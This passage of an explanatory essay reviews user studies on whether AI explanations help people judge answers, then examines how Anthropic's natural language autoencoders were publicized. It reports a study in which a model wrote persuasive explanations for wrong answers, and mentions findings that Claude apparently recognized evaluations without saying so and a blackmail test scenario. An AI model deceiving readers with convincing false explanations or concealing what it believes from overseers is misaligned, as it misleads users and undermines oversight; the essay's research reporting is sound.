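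They also write that only the for-and-against text led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. In their results, the summary did this too. The reasoning trace did as well as the for-and-against text if we measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones by the gap between the first two columns. That gap was 21 points for both and 6 points for the answer alone.

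Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, and the 95% confidence interval for the answer alone runs from 44% to 64%. The researchers compared every other condition only with the for-and-against text, so they did not test whether an explanation is worse than no explanation. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements were significant. People were more accurate overall with the for-and-against text than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. The for-and-against text is promising, but the study provides no good evidence that the other explanations did harm.

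It's also unclear why arguments on both sides would help. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 has solved an integral correctly. The "against" part lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that R1 made. Text like this may mainly remind readers that the answer could be wrong. If so, they should accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect. Yet people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same as people who saw only the answer, and were somewhat better at choosing which to accept.

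How much an explanation helped may depend on what the reader already knew. Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they knew the solution, might be able to find it, or couldn't solve the problem. When they knew the solution, they judged the answer correctly 80% of the time without an explanation. When they couldn't solve the problem, they were right 47% of the time without an explanation, 51% with the one-sided explanation, 57% with the for-and-against text and 59% with the trace. These groups are even smaller, so the figures are only suggestive.

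### Which explanations seemed helpful

After each answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the for-and-against texts, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. These differences are much better supported than the ones in the table.

The order is almost the reverse of what we would want. The trace is the only one of the four that R1 wrote while working on the problem, and even a trace may leave out what decided the answer. The one-sided explanation came from a different model, which received only the problem and R1's answer and was told to explain why the answer was correct. Yet participants found this explanation the most helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it was very plausible but could be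 faithful only by luck.

A trace that people found helpful also made them less careful. They accepted 87% of the answers that came with such a trace and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may be a sign that R1 had difficulty with the question, in which case readers have good reason to distrust it. A summary that tidies up the trace could remove that sign.

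Other research also suggests that readers can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. In a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, people who saw answers in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it.

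Many people don't distinguish between an explanation that supports an answer and an account of how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or cited sources. Some of those who knew most about language models disagreed, and one described ChatGPT as "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

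### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight questions with two possible answers, helped by a supposed AI called Theta whose responses had been prepared in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither, and every participant saw every combination. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

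The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is the average accuracy over right and wrong answers, calculated from the published figures.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 44% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
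| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 51% |

People agreed with an answer without an explanation more often when it was wrong, probably because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sound likely. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points for right answers and by 5 points for wrong ones. Taken alone, a 5-point rise among 308 people could be due to chance. In the exam study, the one-sided explanation also had a larger effect on right answers than on wrong ones. In both experiments, explanations made people more willing to agree, and overall accuracy rose slightly.

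Participants seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. When they rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7, explanations of right and wrong answers both averaged 5.5. Explanations also made participants less curious. When Theta was right and gave only an answer, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%, and the figure was almost the same when Theta was wrong.

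Sources worked better, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links that chatbots provide. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful. When an explanation has no sources, readers can only judge the text itself.

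Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants still agreed with these three wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so the difference may come from the three questions themselves.

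### When a model tries to make a wrong answer convincing

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations meant to deceive, unlike those in the experiments above. A language model wrote short explanations for right and wrong answers to questions from many subjects, following instructions on how to present its case. The 205 participants each rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7.

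Participants also gave a reason for each rating, and about 65% of the time they cited the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Readers who know the subject, and so need explanations least, can therefore often catch mistakes.

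The study may somewhat overstate how dangerous explanations are in practice. Fan and colleagues removed the least convincing explanations before showing participants the rest. They also asked how much people trusted each answer, not whether they would act on it. The average rating, about 4.5, was only slightly above the middle of the scale. Still, a company that wanted customers to accept its decisions could filter its explanations in the same way.

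Telling readers how reliable an answer is may help them less than hoped. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people saw an AI system's confidence in each prediction. Their trust came to match the system's confidence more closely, but their decisions didn't improve, because right and wrong answers can both have a confidence of 80%. A published error rate for an explanation tool would have the same limit, since a reader who knows that a quarter of the tool's claims are false still has to work out which ones.

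### Finding a way into a knowledge graph

Graphs raise a different difficulty because many readers don't know how to read them. McNamara, Hederman and O'Sullivan (2026), in *The Initial Exploration Problem in Knowledge Graph Exploration*, describe three barriers for someone who opens an unfamiliar knowledge graph. The person doesn't know what the graph contains, how it is organised, or how to write a query in its query language.

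One example from McNamara and colleagues is a graph of Irish history with 2.9 million triples, which historians and computer scientists built to help reconstruct records destroyed in 1922. A visitor who looks for a famous event might find nothing, or find it with few links to anything else, and learn little about the rest of the graph. Letting people ask questions in plain English removes the need for a query language, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to ask. McNamara and colleagues want interfaces to begin by showing what a graph covers. They argue from earlier research and report no experiment of their own, so how often each barrier stops people is still unknown.

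A short path used as an explanation avoids two of these problems. A doctor who sees a path from a disease to a drug doesn't have to know what else is in the graph or how to search it. She still has to know what each link means, and the same arrow can stand for a fact about the world or an effect inside a model. Someone who opened the whole graph that Winnicki and colleagues built from a biology textbook would probably face all three problems, and would also have to learn that the phrases on its links came partly from a labelling model.

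One way to help readers judge an answer is to explain the search instead of the graph. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a question into a database query and then explains the query step by step. In the paper's example, a user asks who wrote "graphclust" and gets no result. The first step in the explanation is to find a publication with that name. The user replies that graphclust is a software package, the model changes the query, and the database returns the author.

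This explanation is useful because it describes the query that actually ran, and the user had information the model lacked. The model had checked its own first query and rated it sensible. The paper's main test measures how accurately models describe 90 queries about films, some with deliberate errors such as actors who "eat" a film. It doesn't measure whether users understand the descriptions, and a user might misread an accurate one.

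### Generated text compared with templates

A program can also describe a graph system's steps by filling in sentence templates, which is less flexible but safer. Schiese, Perevalov and Both (2025), in *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems*, compared such templates with text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their question-answering system has separate components, such as one that finds names in a question and another that builds a database query. The researchers explained both the query each component uses to request data and the triples it returns.

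Three people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For the queries, the templates scored 3.67 for correctness and the generated texts scored between 4.50 and 4.72. The gap in usefulness was smaller, with 3.67 for the templates and 3.78 to 4.11 for the generated texts. For the triples, the scores hardly differed, with 3.70 for the templates, 3.59 for GPT-3.5 and 3.71 for GPT-4.

Schiese and colleagues conclude that generated explanations mostly do better "according to the users' ratings". But the three raters were researchers in question answering and linked data, so their ratings don't show what an ordinary user would find clear. For someone without that training, the type of error may matter more than the average score. One generated text presented an identification number as a confidence score and named a graph entry that didn't exist. A template may be clumsy, but it can't invent an entry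 because it copies its values straight from the data. An expert could notice the invented entry by looking at the triples, which most users would never open.

### How Anthropic and the press presented NLAs

None of these studies tested lay readers on explanations drawn from activations, and Anthropic's announcement of its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reports no such test. Researchers could run one using the exam study's design. Some readers would see an NLA's description of what a model was doing, others a description of an unrelated activation, and others only the conversation. All would then predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. If the first two groups did equally well, the real descriptions would have taught readers nothing about the model, even if readers liked them.

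Public descriptions of NLAs present them as a way of reading thoughts. Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The company compares activations to human brain activity, writes that they "encode Claude's thoughts", and introduces the method as one that literally speaks for itself. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts the public NLAs, writes that people can use them to "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English". According to Šekrst and Geld, the Japanese news site GIGAZINE described NLAs as converting an AI's thoughts into language, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr wrote that they reveal the actual thoughts of large models.

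The technical paper is worded more carefully than the announcement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the descriptions "plausible interpretations" of what happens inside a model and acknowledge that nobody can observe what it believes. Šekrst and Geld therefore blame the announcement for the talk of thoughts. The paper is not entirely neutral, though, since its abstract mentions cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

 

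The two texts differ most clearly in how they present numbers. The announcement says NLAs indicate "Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in a coding benchmark, but omits the paper's caution that such figures are only useful for comparisons. It also prints the line about "a constructed scenario" from the blackmail test, above a caption saying the NLA's text "reveals its suspicions". The verbalizer wrote that line, but because it is in the first person, it reads like a confession from Claude.

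Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about "true thoughts" will treat an NLA's description as testimony, or treat the absence of suspicious text as proof of innocence. The second mistake may be more serious, because the NLA sometimes missed suspicions that Claude had put in writing. Šekrst and Geld also expect some people to take the descriptions as evidence that Claude is conscious. Nobody has yet measured how often readers draw these conclusions.

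Anthropic's announcement names false descriptions as the most important limitation, and adds that invented details are easy to catch by comparing them with the original text. An auditor with the transcript can do that, but ordinary readers may not bother, given that most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source. Even readers who check the transcript may not be able to tell whether a claim about what Claude was thinking is true.
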